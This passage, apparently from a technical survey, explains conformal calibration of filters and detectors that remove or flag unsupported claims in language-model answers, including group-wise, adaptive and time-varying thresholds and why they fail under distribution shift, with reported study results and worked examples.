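Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 requests for biographies, 50 search questions from Natural Questions and 50 maths problems. Their best score was the number of times a claim reappeared in five other answers to the same prompt, which is a consistency score rather than an attribution score. They used Google to check their labels, which measured whether claims were true, not whether supplied passages supported them. The calibration works the same way with either kind of label.

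About a quarter of the original biographies were free of false or unverifiable claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% by removing around half of the claims. For search questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points. For maths questions, removing only about 10% of the claims produced a similar improvement.

The filtered biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy kept his newspaper work, books and teaching, but lost his birth date, his birthplace and a claim about award nominations. For an athlete named Luis Guillermo Rivera, the output was only a statement of uncertainty and a recommendation to use a search engine.

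Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a looser target that requires only a chosen share of the remaining claims to be correct, such as 70% for biographies. This let the program keep more claims, but they describe the gains as small.

### Empty answers count as correct

A filter can meet any target by deleting every claim, because an answer with no claims has no unsupported ones and counts as a success. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore recommend reporting how many answers keep at least one claim and how many of those are fully correct. They also measure whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the question, because filtering can't correct a claim or add a missing one.

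Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, report the first two measures for agentic retrieval, in which a language model decides whether to search again or stop. The program searched Wikipedia text with the original question, and the model could then write up to two more queries before answering. Rehman and Yeh tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 60 questions from each of three data sets. They generated each answer once, then split the 60 answers in 100 different ways into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing.

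The table gives averages over these splits. Its first column of results is for unfiltered answers, and the others are for a 95% target.

| Model and data set | Fully supported, unfiltered | Non-empty | Claims kept | Fully supported, if non-empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 81.40% | 36.47% | 23.57% | 95.23% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 65.33% | 17.23% | 10.72% | 89.14% |
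| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 85.33% | 51.20% | 43.16% | 95.56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 70.87% | 38.73% | 27.06% | 93.26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 64.83% | 21.00% | 11.77% | 91.47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 66.80% | 60.17% | 39.13% | 94.56% |

On Natural Questions, GPT-6 Luna's filtered answers were non-empty only 17.23% of the time, and 89.14% of those were fully supported. That is below 95%, yet the system met its target. Let *N* be the event that at least one claim remains, and *S* the event that every remaining claim is supported. Rehman and Yeh write the overall rate as

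P(*S*) = 1 − P(*N*) + P(*N*) × P(*S* | *N*)

With these figures, it is 0.8277 + 0.1723 × 0.8914, or about 98%. Empty answers contribute 83 of those 98 percentage points. The total is approximate because 89.14% is an average of rates from splits with different numbers of non-empty answers.

Rearranging the formula shows how little the guarantee promises to someone who receives an answer:

P(*S* | *N*) ≥ 1 − α / P(*N*)

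With α = 0.05 and 17.23% of answers non-empty, the lower limit on the share of non-empty answers with no unsupported claims is 71%. If fewer than 5% of answers were non-empty, every non-empty answer could contain an unsupported claim without violating the guarantee.

The next table converts the results for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions into rounded counts per 1,000 questions.

| Target | Fully supported answers | Answers with an unsupported claim | Empty answers |
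|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 653 | 347 | 0 |
| 80% | 619 | 174 | 207 |
| 90% | 434 | 79 | 486 |
| 95% | 154 | 19 | 828 |

An 80% target halves the number of bad answers and loses few good ones. Raising the target from 90% to 95% avoids about 60 more bad answers but loses about 280 good ones, so it makes sense only if a bad answer does more than about 4.6 times as much harm as losing a good one. This comparison makes strict targets look better than they are, because many of the remaining good answers are shorter than the originals.

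On TriviaQA, GPT-6 Luna already met the 80% target before filtering, with 85.33% of its answers fully supported. The filter kept 98% of the claims, and the share of non-empty answers that were fully supported rose only to 85.66%.

The scoring method probably causes part of the loss at strict targets. For each passage, Rehman and Yeh multiply its similarity to the query that found it by its similarity to the claim, then use the highest product as the claim's score. This score measures closeness of topic, so a claim with the right event but the wrong date can score highly. One such claim gives its answer a high *V* and can raise the threshold for every other answer. Sinha found the same weakness in embedding scores on HaluEval.

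A verifier that compares the meaning of the claim and the passage might keep more claims. In Chen and colleagues' tests on biographies, a small entailment model that read the whole reference document did at least as well as language models asked for a confidence score. They estimate that it used about 3% as much computation as the open model gpt-oss-20b on the same amount of text. But at strict targets, every scoring method they tried lost most of the true claims.

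A stricter target doesn't always improve the answers that remain. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) had earlier tested a system that rewrote its query after each search. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, raising the target from 85% to 95% cut the share of non-empty answers from 46.43% to 9.70%. The share of non-empty answers that were fully supported fell slightly, from 74.34% to 71.72%, while the overall rate, including empty answers, reached 96.43%. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B, but Rehman and Yeh did not run a matched comparison of the two search methods. The results therefore don't show whether agentic retrieval makes filtering work better.

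The agentic study also reports its results with more decimals than its sample size justifies. The 100 splits reuse the same 60 answers, so they reduce the noise from dividing the data but add no new questions. Even the unfiltered rate of 65% for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions has a 95% interval from roughly 52% to 76%. At the 95% target, an average test half contained only about five non-empty answers. With 30 calibration answers, *k* is 30 at that target, so the threshold was the highest *V* in the calibration half, and a single wrong label could set it.

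GPT-6 Luna and Llama each assigned those labels to the claims in their own answers, which makes comparisons between the two models unreliable. Rehman and Yeh also selected questions for which Wikipedia contained usable evidence, so results could differ with a less suitable collection of documents.

### When one claim depends on another

Deleting a step from a proof may make the remaining steps hard to understand, whereas a biography usually still makes sense without one of its sentences. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model's solution to a problem about points on a straight line. The solution calculates the slope in two ways, sets the results equal and solves for an unknown. A filter that treats claims separately deleted the second calculation but kept the step that sets "these" equal. Every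 remaining claim was true, but a reader couldn't follow the argument.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require coherent factuality, which means that each remaining claim must follow from the claims before it, together with the question and accepted background knowledge. This is stricter than checking each claim alone.

To apply it, GPT-4o builds a dependency graph, with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. Each claim also gets a risk score, with higher scores meaning less reliable claims. For a given risk limit, the program keeps the claims at or below the limit, then removes any that depend on a removed claim.

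Suppose claim A has a risk of 0.1, B has 0.4 and C has 0.2, and C depends on both A and B. With a limit of 0.3, A and C are both within the limit, but C is removed because it depends on B, which exceeds it. Only A remains. With a limit of 0.4, all three remain. Raising the limit therefore produces longer and longer answers, each of which includes every claim that its other claims depend on.

For each calibration answer, the program records the risk limit at which this series first stops being coherent and correct. The conformal rule then sets a limit low enough to stay below the corresponding point for a new answer with probability at least 1 − α. The argument is the same as for *V*, but with risk instead of support and sets of claims instead of single claims.

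If people judge the resulting sets of claims directly, the guarantee holds even when the graph is poor, though a poor graph can still make the program delete too much. Labelling takes less work if people judge each claim once, assuming that everything it depends on is true, but those labels are only reliable if the graph is right. On problems from the MATH data set, Rubin-Toles and colleagues calibrated with these claim-by-claim labels and checked the results against human judgments of whole sets. The coherence rates met their targets.

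At 90% coherent factuality, the method kept close to 80% of the claims, and at 85% it kept nearly 90%. The best version at strict targets averaged each claim's own risk with the median risk of the claims that followed from it. Filtering each claim separately missed the coherence targets. Afterwards removing the steps whose supporting claims had been filtered out restored coherence but overshot the target, so this approach kept fewer claims than calibrating on the graph at the same requested rate.

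A coherent answer can still stop before the conclusion. At the 90% target, 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same share as with separate filtering. Rubin-Toles and colleagues then gave the remaining steps back to the model and asked it to finish the solution. At a 95% target, the error rate fell from 28% to 10% with coherent steps, but only to 26% with separately filtered ones. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover these completed solutions, because the model adds new claims after the filter has run.

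The method also depends on text with a logical order. All of the first ten graphs from GPT-4o met the formal requirements, compared with four of ten from Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o had trouble with long solutions, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained loops. The simpler filter is probably the better choice for most cited answers, since they report facts rather than derive them.

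### Deleting, flagging or rewriting

A program can delete the claims that fall below the threshold, flag them, or replace them with something vaguer. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) illustrates these options with the sentence "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", where the move is doubtful.

| Action | What the reader receives | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
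| Delete | "He studied architecture [..]" | All the remaining claims, if merging adds none |
| Flag | The original sentence, with the move highlighted | All the claims without a flag |
| Rewrite | "He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s" | Nothing about the new wording, unless calibration included it |

Deleting and flagging can use the same τ with the same guarantee, since the unflagged claims are exactly the ones that deletion would keep. Flagging never produces an empty answer, and a reader can check the doubtful claims. But a strict target would flag most of the answer. For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, the filter removed about 89% of claims at the 95% target, although only about 24% of the original claims were unsupported. If the filter had flagged those claims instead, at most about a quarter of the flags would have marked unsupported claims.

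Deletion hides these mistakes from the reader. It can also make a supported claim misleading. If an answer reports that a drug worked in one trial and failed in a larger one, and the filter removes only the second claim, the reader learns only that the drug worked. A mark such as "[..]" at least shows that something is missing. Most of the six people Do and Geyer interviewed about the design preferred it to an unmarked deletion or a long explanation.

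In their main experiment, 148 people completed four tasks, each time reading an AI-generated answer and then answering questions. Readers trusted the answers more when doubtful content was deleted or made vague than when it was highlighted, and they rated the answers' quality about the same. However, the researchers used human labels to choose which facts to hide, and they corrected the vague versions by hand. If an automatic filter left some errors in place, the extra trust could do harm.

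In *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), participants preferred a version of the answer that coloured every phrase by its factuality score. They trusted it more than an unmarked answer and found its accuracy easier to check.

Rewriting a claim keeps more information than deleting it, but the rewritten claim can also be wrong. If the architect moved in 1948, changing the date to "in the 1950s" still leaves the claim false. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof can cover rewriting if the program prepares a series of increasingly cautious versions, ending with one that makes no claim. The calibration score is the lowest threshold at which the chosen version, and every more cautious one, is correct. Calibration would be more expensive than for deletion because people would have to label the rewritten versions as well as the original claims.

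## Thresholds that change with the input, the group or time

Suppose a detector checks claims about history and medicine, and half of the unsupported claims come from each topic. With one shared threshold, the detector misses 2% of the unsupported history claims and 18% of the unsupported medical ones. It misses 10% overall, so it meets a 10% limit on misses even though it far exceeds that limit for medicine.

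A conformal limit allows this because it holds on average over all inputs. Researchers have proposed several remedies and call most of them adaptive, but the methods adapt different things and give different guarantees.

| What adapts | Labels needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold per group | Unsupported claims from every group | The miss limit holds in each group |
| Probabilities, by group (multicalibration) | Supported and unsupported claims from every group | Stated risks are roughly right in each group, with no limit on misses |
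| Threshold as a function of the prompt | Answers with labelled claims | The target holds in each group that the function includes |
| Threshold weighted by the current mix of topics | Unsupported claims from each topic, but none from new traffic | The limit holds on average over the new mix, if the program estimates topics well enough |
| Threshold updated after each result | A continuing supply, including labels for accepted claims | The long-run average miss rate approaches the limit |
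| Running average of past scores | None | None |

### A separate threshold for each group

The most direct remedy is to apply the conformal rule separately to each topic's unsupported claims. In the example, the medical threshold rises until the detector misses about 10% of the unsupported medical claims, which also increases false flags on medical text. The history threshold falls, which reduces false flags but raises the history miss rate from 2% to 10%. An operator who doesn't want that can keep the original history threshold.

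Separate thresholds need far more labels than a single threshold. If 99 unsupported claims are split equally among 11 topics, each topic has nine, the minimum for a 10% tolerance. The standard deviation of each topic's catch rate is then about 9 percentage points, compared with 3 when all 99 claims are pooled to set one threshold. Collecting 99 unsupported claims for every topic would take about 21,800 labelled claims in total if 5% of claims are unsupported. Rare topics need deliberate sampling, because a random sample of 1,000 claims would include only about ten from a topic that makes up 1% of traffic, and perhaps none of those would be unsupported.

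Groups can also overlap. A claim about the history of medicine belongs to both history and medicine, which have different thresholds. Using the higher threshold keeps misses within the limit in both groups, because it flags everything that either threshold would flag, but it also produces more false flags.

### Why no method can cover every input

Smaller groups give more specific guarantees, so an operator might want a 90% catch rate for every individual input. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) notes that no method can guarantee this exactly and still give informative results without strong assumptions about the data.

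To guarantee a 90% catch rate for every type of question, however rare, a program would have to flag almost every claim at least 90% of the time. Some types could be so rare that the calibration set almost certainly contains no examples of them. The verifier might give unsupported claims about such a type very low scores, or it might give them all 0.99. The calibration data look the same in both cases, so the program has to choose the same threshold, and the guarantee must hold even in the second case. Any new question could be of such a type, so this applies to all questions.

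One option is to assume that similar inputs have similar error rates. Another is to provide guarantees only for groups or features chosen in advance, as the next two methods do.

### Probabilities that hold within each group

A calibrated probability, like a shared threshold, can be wrong for particular topics. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, compare questions about US state capitals with requests for academic citations to theorems. Suppose a detector gives both kinds of answer a 30% chance of being wrong. If the two kinds are equally common, and 10% of the answers about capitals and 50% of the citations are wrong, the detector is calibrated overall but overestimates the risk of error for capitals and underestimates it for citations.

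Multicalibration requires the stated probability to be right within every group *g* in a chosen list:

P(wrong | stated chance = *p*, group = *g*) = *p*

The groups may overlap, so the program can't simply recalibrate each one separately. The basic algorithm corrects one error at a time:

1. Round all the stated probabilities to a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
2. For each combination of group and probability, compute the gap between the share of labelled answers that were wrong and the stated probability.
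3. Find the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by its share of the data.
4. Add the gap to the probabilities in that combination, round again and repeat until every group's error is within a set tolerance.

Suppose 50 maths answers have a stated risk of 0.3, but 25 of them are wrong. The gap is 0.2, so the algorithm raises their risk to 0.5. Some of these answers may also belong to a group of questions that need high-school knowledge. The correction changes that group's gap too, so the algorithm must check every combination of group and risk level again. It always stops, because each round lowers the Brier score. With a tolerance of 0.1, it takes fewer than 400 rounds.

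Language-model prompts don't come with group labels, so Detommaso and colleagues create them in two ways. They either cluster prompts whose embeddings are close together or ask a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it is ambiguous or involves mathematics. The groups based on questions are easier for people to understand, but the extra questions add cost and delay to every new answer.

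The basic algorithm tends to overfit because a combination of one group and one probability may contain only a few answers. Detommaso and colleagues therefore made three changes. Their version corrects larger sets, such as all the maths answers with a probability of 0.3 or higher. It fits a straight line to the log-odds in each set, as Platt scaling does, instead of adding a constant. It also stops when the error on separate validation data no longer falls, or when the next set to correct is too small.

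The test used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The groups came from a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions, but the test measured calibration within MMLU's own topics. The table gives the average squared gap between stated and actual probabilities, weighting each of 16 topics equally.

| Method | Uses groups | Average squared calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | No | 0.091 |
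| Basic multicalibration | Yes | 0.041 |
| Histogram binning | No | 0.032 |
| Linear scaling of log-odds | No | 0.027 |
| Revised multicalibration | Yes | 0.023 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary recalibration. The revised method beat linear scaling on all 16 topics, but usually by a small margin, and the basic version was worse on average than both methods that ignored groups. For the "miscellaneous" topic, even the revised method increased the error, from 0.026 to 0.030. An average squared error of 0.023 still corresponds to a typical gap of about 15 percentage points, although chance variation in small topics may account for part of it. The labels in these tests marked whether answers were correct, so the gains for attribution scores could differ.

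Multicalibration suits thresholds based on how bad a miss is relative to a false flag. If a miss is 20 times as bad, flagging claims whose probability of error is above 4.8% is right for every group whose probabilities are calibrated. Multicalibration doesn't limit the miss rate in each group, though. If every claim in one topic has a 4% risk of error and the detector estimates that risk correctly, it accepts them all and misses every error in that topic.

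### A threshold computed from the prompt

Cherian and colleagues extend Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, which uses a single threshold. For a 90% target, that threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of *V*, the highest score of any unsupported claim in each calibration answer.

The same percentile can be found by minimising an average penalty, called the pinball loss:

- (1 − α) × (*V* − τ) if *V* is above τ
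- α × (τ − *V*) if *V* is at or below τ

With α = 0.1, the penalty for a threshold that is too low is nine times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount. The total penalty is lowest when about 90% of answers have a *V* below the threshold.

Cherian and colleagues replace the single number with a formula that uses features *X* of the prompt and response:

τ(*X*) = β₀ + β₁*X*₁ + … + β_d*X*_d

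The features can be numbers, such as how often people view a Wikipedia page, or ones and zeros that mark group membership. Fitting the weights β to the calibration answers alone would make the formula fit those answers better than new ones, so the program includes the new answer in the fit. It tries different values for that answer's unknown *V*, refits the formula for each and uses the highest value that doesn't exceed the threshold fitted with it. A small random adjustment then makes the success rate match the target exactly instead of slightly exceeding it.

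If the features mark groups, the filtered answer is fully supported with probability 1 − α in every group, even when groups overlap. A numerical feature gives a weaker guarantee. Deviations from the 1 − α rate average to zero when weighted by that feature, but the rate can fall below 1 − α at some of its values.

Cherian and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. They relaxed the target to allow up to three false claims per biography, because their scores only weakly predicted which claims were false. The ordinary filter's error rate varied with how often the subject's page was viewed. The fitted threshold kept the rate close to the target across popular and obscure subjects by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about popular ones. The evidence is thinnest for the most obscure people, because pages with fewer than 100 monthly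 views made up only 1.5% of the data, or about 88 biographies in each calibration set.

### Letting the promised level vary

Cherian and colleagues asked a language model how often people need a shingles vaccine. Setting the target at a 90% chance of no false claims meant deleting nearly the whole response. Their second method lowers the target instead, so the reader gets nearly the whole response and is told that it has a 63% chance of containing no false claims.

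The program chooses the level using a separate set of labelled answers. For each answer, it finds the smallest error tolerance at which the filter would keep at least 70% of the claims. It then fits a function to predict that tolerance from the prompt's features and uses the prediction, α(*X*), in the pinball loss for that prompt. Cherian and colleagues never let the tolerance fall below 10%, so the stated probability never exceeds 90%.

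The stated level is only useful if it is calibrated. For a chosen range of levels *I* and a group *G*, the method can guarantee that

P(no false claims | level in *I*, prompt in *G*) = average stated level for *I* and *G*

Among prompts in one group with stated levels between 70% and 80%, for example, the share of fully correct answers should match the average stated level. This requires the threshold formula to include features that mark each combination of range and group. If the formula has only a constant, the guarantee covers only the overall average, so answers with a stated level of 60% and answers with a stated level of 90% could both be fully correct 75% of the time. In a simulation of this case, the true rate had no relation to the stated one.

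The main experiment used about 4,900 medical questions from four collections. Every filter had to remove all unsubstantiated claims at its stated level. Cherian and colleagues also trained the score by adjusting the weights of four existing confidence measures so that the filter would keep more claims. Changing the weights also changes the threshold, so the training algorithm has to account for both.

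| Filter | Stated level | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the claim in repeated answers | 90% | 24% on average |
| Trained combination of four scores | 90% | 39% on average |
| Trained combination, varying level | About 50% to 85% | At least 70% in most answers |

The stated levels matched the measured rates closely over 100 random splits, each with 2,354 calibration answers and 500 test answers. But GPT-3.5-Turbo both wrote the answers and labeled whether the reference answers supported each claim. Many of the reference answers also came from language models, and only 201 questions had gold-standard answers from physicians. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict these labels, but not that a patient could rely on a stated 63%.

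Training the score can also undo the benefit of an adaptive threshold. In another simulation, a score trained under only the average guarantee gave shorter prediction intervals, but their success rate fell far below the target where the outcomes varied most. Training with the conditional method kept the success rate close to the target throughout.

Varying the level makes answers more useful but shifts the risk to the reader. About 37% of answers with a stated level of 63% would contain a false claim. For medical text, an operator might instead set stricter levels for prompts with higher stakes, as Cherian and colleagues also suggest.

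### When the mix of topics is unknown

In the example with history and medicine, the shared threshold catches 98% of unsupported history claims and 82% of medical ones. If medicine grows from 50% to 80% of the unsupported claims, the average catch rate falls to 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 82%, or 85%. Separate thresholds that each catch 90% would keep the average at 90% for any mixture of the two topics, but the program has to know which topic each claim belongs to.

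*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* handles uncertain topics with a classifier that estimates the probability λₖ that a new input comes from topic *k*. In terms of flags, the method chooses the lowest τ for which

Σ over topics λₖ × *m*ₖ(τ) / (*n*ₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Here *n*ₖ is the number of unsupported calibration claims in topic *k*, and *m*ₖ(τ) is how many of them score at or below τ. Suppose there are two topics with 99 such claims each, and medicine has a weight of 0.8. At the old threshold, the counts are 82 for medicine and 98 for the other topic, so the sum is 0.852 and τ has to rise. If a higher τ gives counts of 88 and 99, the sum is 0.902, which is enough.

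The program can estimate the weights for each input or average them over a batch of new inputs. The guarantee for single inputs requires the classifier's probabilities to be calibrated within each possible mix of topics. The batch version only requires them to be right on average in each mix, which is easier to achieve, but its guarantee applies only to the mix as a whole. If history and medicine contribute equally, the batch version can choose the same threshold as at the start of this section, with miss rates of 2% and 18%.

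When the threshold is meant to limit misses, the weights must also match the mix of unsupported claims, which may differ from the mix in the traffic. If half of all claims are medical and half are about history, and 15% of the medical claims but only 5% of the history claims are unsupported, then medical claims make up 75% of the unsupported claims and should have a weight of 0.75.

The method worked well on images. The test measured how often a set of suggested labels included the right one, over 100 random mixtures of 26 image categories. With a 90% target and one of the scoring methods, an ordinary conformal threshold averaged 90.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points between mixtures. Weighting each image separately reduced the standard deviation to 0.9 points, and weighting by batch reduced it to 0.6. Always using the threshold for the hardest category also met the target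 in every mixture, but was far more cautious than necessary.

The hallucination test used a different version, which doesn't need topic labels and has no proof. For each new question, it keeps the fixed share of calibration questions whose embeddings are most similar and gives the closer ones more weight. Llama 3 8B answered trivia questions and school maths problems, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were correct. The calibration data came from 819 questions of each kind. The researchers then varied the mix of trivia and maths in the test set.

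With three uncertainty scores, the average catch rate roughly followed the target for both ordinary and weighted thresholds. The ordinary threshold's catch rate varied widely between mixtures, while the weighted threshold's catch rate stayed much closer to the target. This was a fairly easy test, because an embedding model can readily tell trivia from maths. Two medical specialties that use similar words but have different error rates would be harder to separate.

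### Thresholds that change over time

All the methods so far choose their thresholds from a fixed set of labels. Adaptive conformal inference keeps adjusting as new labels arrive. It has a working tolerance *a*ₜ, which it uses in place of α when it computes the conformal threshold. After the *t*-th unsupported claim, the update is

*a*ₜ₊₁ = *a*ₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the detector missed the claim and 0 if it caught it, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working tolerance by 0.009, which leads to more flags. Each catch raises it by 0.001. The two changes balance when the detector misses one unsupported claim in ten.

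This controls the average miss rate without any assumption that new claims resemble old ones. Adding up the updates over *T* unsupported claims gives

miss rate = α + (*a*₁ − *a*_T₊₁) / (γ*T*)

The working tolerance can't fall much below zero, because at zero the detector flags everything and stops missing errors. If the tolerance starts at 0.1, the miss rate can't exceed about 21% over the first 100 unsupported claims or 11% over the first 1,000. A larger γ tightens these limits but makes the threshold swing more. The guarantee covers only the average over time, so a detector could meet it by flagging everything for nine weeks and nothing in the tenth.

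The method also needs labels for claims that the detector accepted. If reviewers read only the flagged claims, the program never records a miss, and its working tolerance rises with every catch. After 900 recorded catches, the tolerance would rise from 0.1 to 1, and the detector would then flag nothing. To avoid this, an operator can update the threshold using only a random sample of all claims. At a base rate of 5%, 1,000 updates would then take about 20,000 labelled claims.

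A threshold based on a running average needs no labels but lacks the guarantee. *Invoke Interfaces Only When Needed* (Zhao, Zhou and Qin, 2025) uses this kind of threshold to decide when a small language model should pass a question to a larger one. The score combines the small model's uncertainty about each token with the attention that later tokens give it, and a higher score means a more suspect answer. The program collects scores from the first five questions. After that, it calls the large model whenever a score reaches the average of all previous scores, and then updates the average.

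This rule compares each answer with the system's earlier answers, so the threshold rises when the answers get worse. Suppose the first 100 scores average 2, then the questions change and the next 100 average 4. The threshold rises from 2 to 3, so the program accepts an answer with a score of 2.5 that it would earlier have sent to the large model. If the answers improve, the threshold falls, and the program keeps sending some of them to the large model even if nearly all are correct.

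Zhao and colleagues show that their score can rank answers well. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, its AUC for Llama 3 8B was 0.87 or 0.90, depending on how they judged correctness. In a test that capped calls to the large model at 40%, choosing questions by score gave better answers than choosing them at random. For one of the large models, the F1 was 24.9 against 21.1. They didn't test the running average separately, so these results support the score more than the threshold. An operator with no labels could get more predictable costs from a fixed review budget, though it wouldn't limit missed errors either.

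Thresholds can also change within a single output. *HALMES* monitors a vision-language model as it describes an image, and computes a risk score from the attention patterns of recent tokens. When the risk is high, it turns on contrastive decoding, a correction that lowers the probability of words the model rates as likely even when the image or prompt is distorted. Two thresholds control the switching. Typically, the correction in such a design starts when the risk rises above the upper threshold and stops when it falls below the lower one. With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.4, the correction would stay on if the risk fell from 0.75 to 0.65 and rose again, whereas a single threshold of 0.7 would turn it off and back on.

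With HALMES, the correction was on for about 70% of the generation steps. In a test on 100 images, averaged over five correction methods, 12.3% of the objects mentioned were hallucinated with HALMES, 13.1% when the correction was always on, and 14.6% when it was on for a random 70% of steps. The timing therefore seems to matter, although the sample is small. A detector that triggers this often can control an automatic correction, but it would flag far too much text for a human to review.

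## Why a calibrated threshold fails on new data

The proof behind a conformal threshold relies on the rank of one new score among the calibration scores and requires all the scores to be exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging system meet this condition, but scores collected before and after a change to the system usually don't.

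The rule that limits misses uses only unsupported claims, so only their scores have to be exchangeable. The limit therefore still holds if only the scores of supported claims change, but it can fail if the scores of unsupported claims change.

### A changed base rate and changed scores

Suppose a detector catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones, and the base rate of unsupported claims then rises from 5% to 20%. If the scores within each class keep the same distribution, both error rates stay the same, so the limit on misses still holds. However, precision rises from 32% to 69%, and the share of accepted claims that are unsupported rises from 0.6% to 2.7%.

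A filter calibrated to return fully supported answers is not protected against a change in the share of answers with errors, because its calibration set includes answers without errors. If the share of answers with an unsupported claim doubles from 20% to 40% and the distribution of scores for those answers stays the same, a filter that failed on 10% of all answers will fail on 20%.

The catch rate changes when unsupported claims start to score differently. A new mix of topics can cause this, as in the history and medicine example, where medical claims became more common.

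A threshold can also fail when a new retriever returns more passages, because a claim's highest score tends to rise with the number of passages. If the scores are independent, a threshold that catches 90% of unsupported claims with five passages catches only 0.9⁴, or 66%, with 20.

Changing the prompt or the claim splitter changes the claims. For example, the old splitter might leave four facts in one claim, while the new one separates them. The verifier then scores a wrong date on its own instead of together with three correct details, and the score may differ. A threshold calibrated on claims from one splitter therefore has no guarantee on claims from the other.

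Changing the verifier's settings can also make a calibrated threshold fail. Suppose a language-model judge gives "yes" a logit 1 higher than "no". At a temperature of 1, the support score is 0.73. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the difference in logits, which raises the score for the same claim to 0.88. With τ at 0.8, the detector flags the claim at the first temperature and accepts it at the second. For a score this simple, the operator can compensate by raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.94.

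In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured this failure on multiple-choice and classification tasks. The conformal method returned a set of answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. They ran eight small models at 12 settings, combining three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures. The table gives average results for 4-bit weights at a temperature of 0.5.

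| Task | Threshold from the same settings | From the other 11 settings, average | From the worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (topic labels) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

The models, questions and correct answers were the same throughout. The failures were largest at low temperatures, but their size was hard to predict. On DBpedia-14, the average under mismatched settings ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for another. Calibrating at every setting and using the most cautious threshold brought nearly all results back to the target, but made the answer sets larger. A hallucination detector can do the equivalent by using the highest τ, which produces more false flags. An operator who controls the verifier can avoid these extra false flags by keeping its settings fixed.

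### From 90% to 37%

Goo and colleagues tested how well their citation threshold transfers to harder errors. The mismatched passages in their QASA calibration set are easy to reject, and AttrScore-3B gave them a mean support score of 0.20. The researchers then applied the threshold to 71 SciFact claims that people had labelled as unsupported. In these pairs, the passage is about the right topic but contradicts the claim, and the mean score was 0.50.

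| Target catch rate | τ | Caught on QASA | Caught on SciFact | 95% interval on SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 | 90% | 37% | 26% to 48% |
| 94% | 0.47 | 94% | 44% | 33% to 55% |
| 98% | 0.63 | 98% | 61% | 49% to 71% |

A threshold set on easy examples to catch 90% of unsupported claims missed more than 60% of them on hard examples. Even a threshold set to catch 98% on the easy examples missed 39% on the hard ones.

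Recalibrating on the SciFact claims raised τ to 0.83 and restored the 90% catch rate. But at that threshold, the detector would flag about 46% of the citations from the literature systems, compared with 2.5–6.1% at the original threshold. If 5% of those citations are unsupported, only about one in ten flagged citations would be unsupported. Goo and colleagues conclude that in this hardest case, the limiting factor is the verifier's ability to separate good citations from bad ones, and that a stronger verifier or human review is necessary.

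The paper describes the SciFact claims as a deliberately hard test and puts the expected catch rate on real citations between 37% and 90%. Human labels for the systems' own citations could have narrowed that range, but the study had none.

They attribute the drop to the difficulty of the errors, which is probably only part of the cause. Supported claims also scored higher on SciFact, with a mean of 0.83 compared with 0.54 on what appears to be QASA. Unsupported claims rose by a similar amount, about 0.3, so the verifier seems to give SciFact's short claims higher scores in general. A threshold could therefore fail in the same way on a new kind of text even if the errors there were no subtler.

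Recalibrating for a new system requires a labeled sample that includes citations the detector accepted. The sample also needs enough unsupported citations, because the calibration rule uses only those. The recommended repair, which is to label at least 200 flagged citations and calibrate again, would fail if taken literally. Every flagged citation scores at or below the old τ, so a threshold calibrated on the unsupported ones among them can't be higher than the old one. In the SciFact test, the new threshold would catch about 33% of unsupported citations, which is 90% of the 37% that the detector already caught.

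Sinha's results contain a similar gap. On a scale where higher scores are more suspect, the threshold was 0.474 for answers swapped between questions and 0.060 for hallucinations written by ChatGPT. Sinha didn't try the first threshold on the second data set. If the scores there follow bell curves with the reported means and spreads, that threshold would catch only about 16% of the hallucinations.

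Sinha read 30 examples from each of two data sets to see why the errors differed. In GPT-3's biographies, 73% of the hallucinations were invented facts absent from the source, while 87% of ChatGPT's were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences. Sinha infers that detection gets harder as models improve, but the evidence for a general trend is weak because the two data sets also involve different tasks. On RAGTruth, the detector's false-flag rate was almost the same for answers from Llama-2 models (86%) and OpenAI models (89%).

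### Planted errors and a different generator

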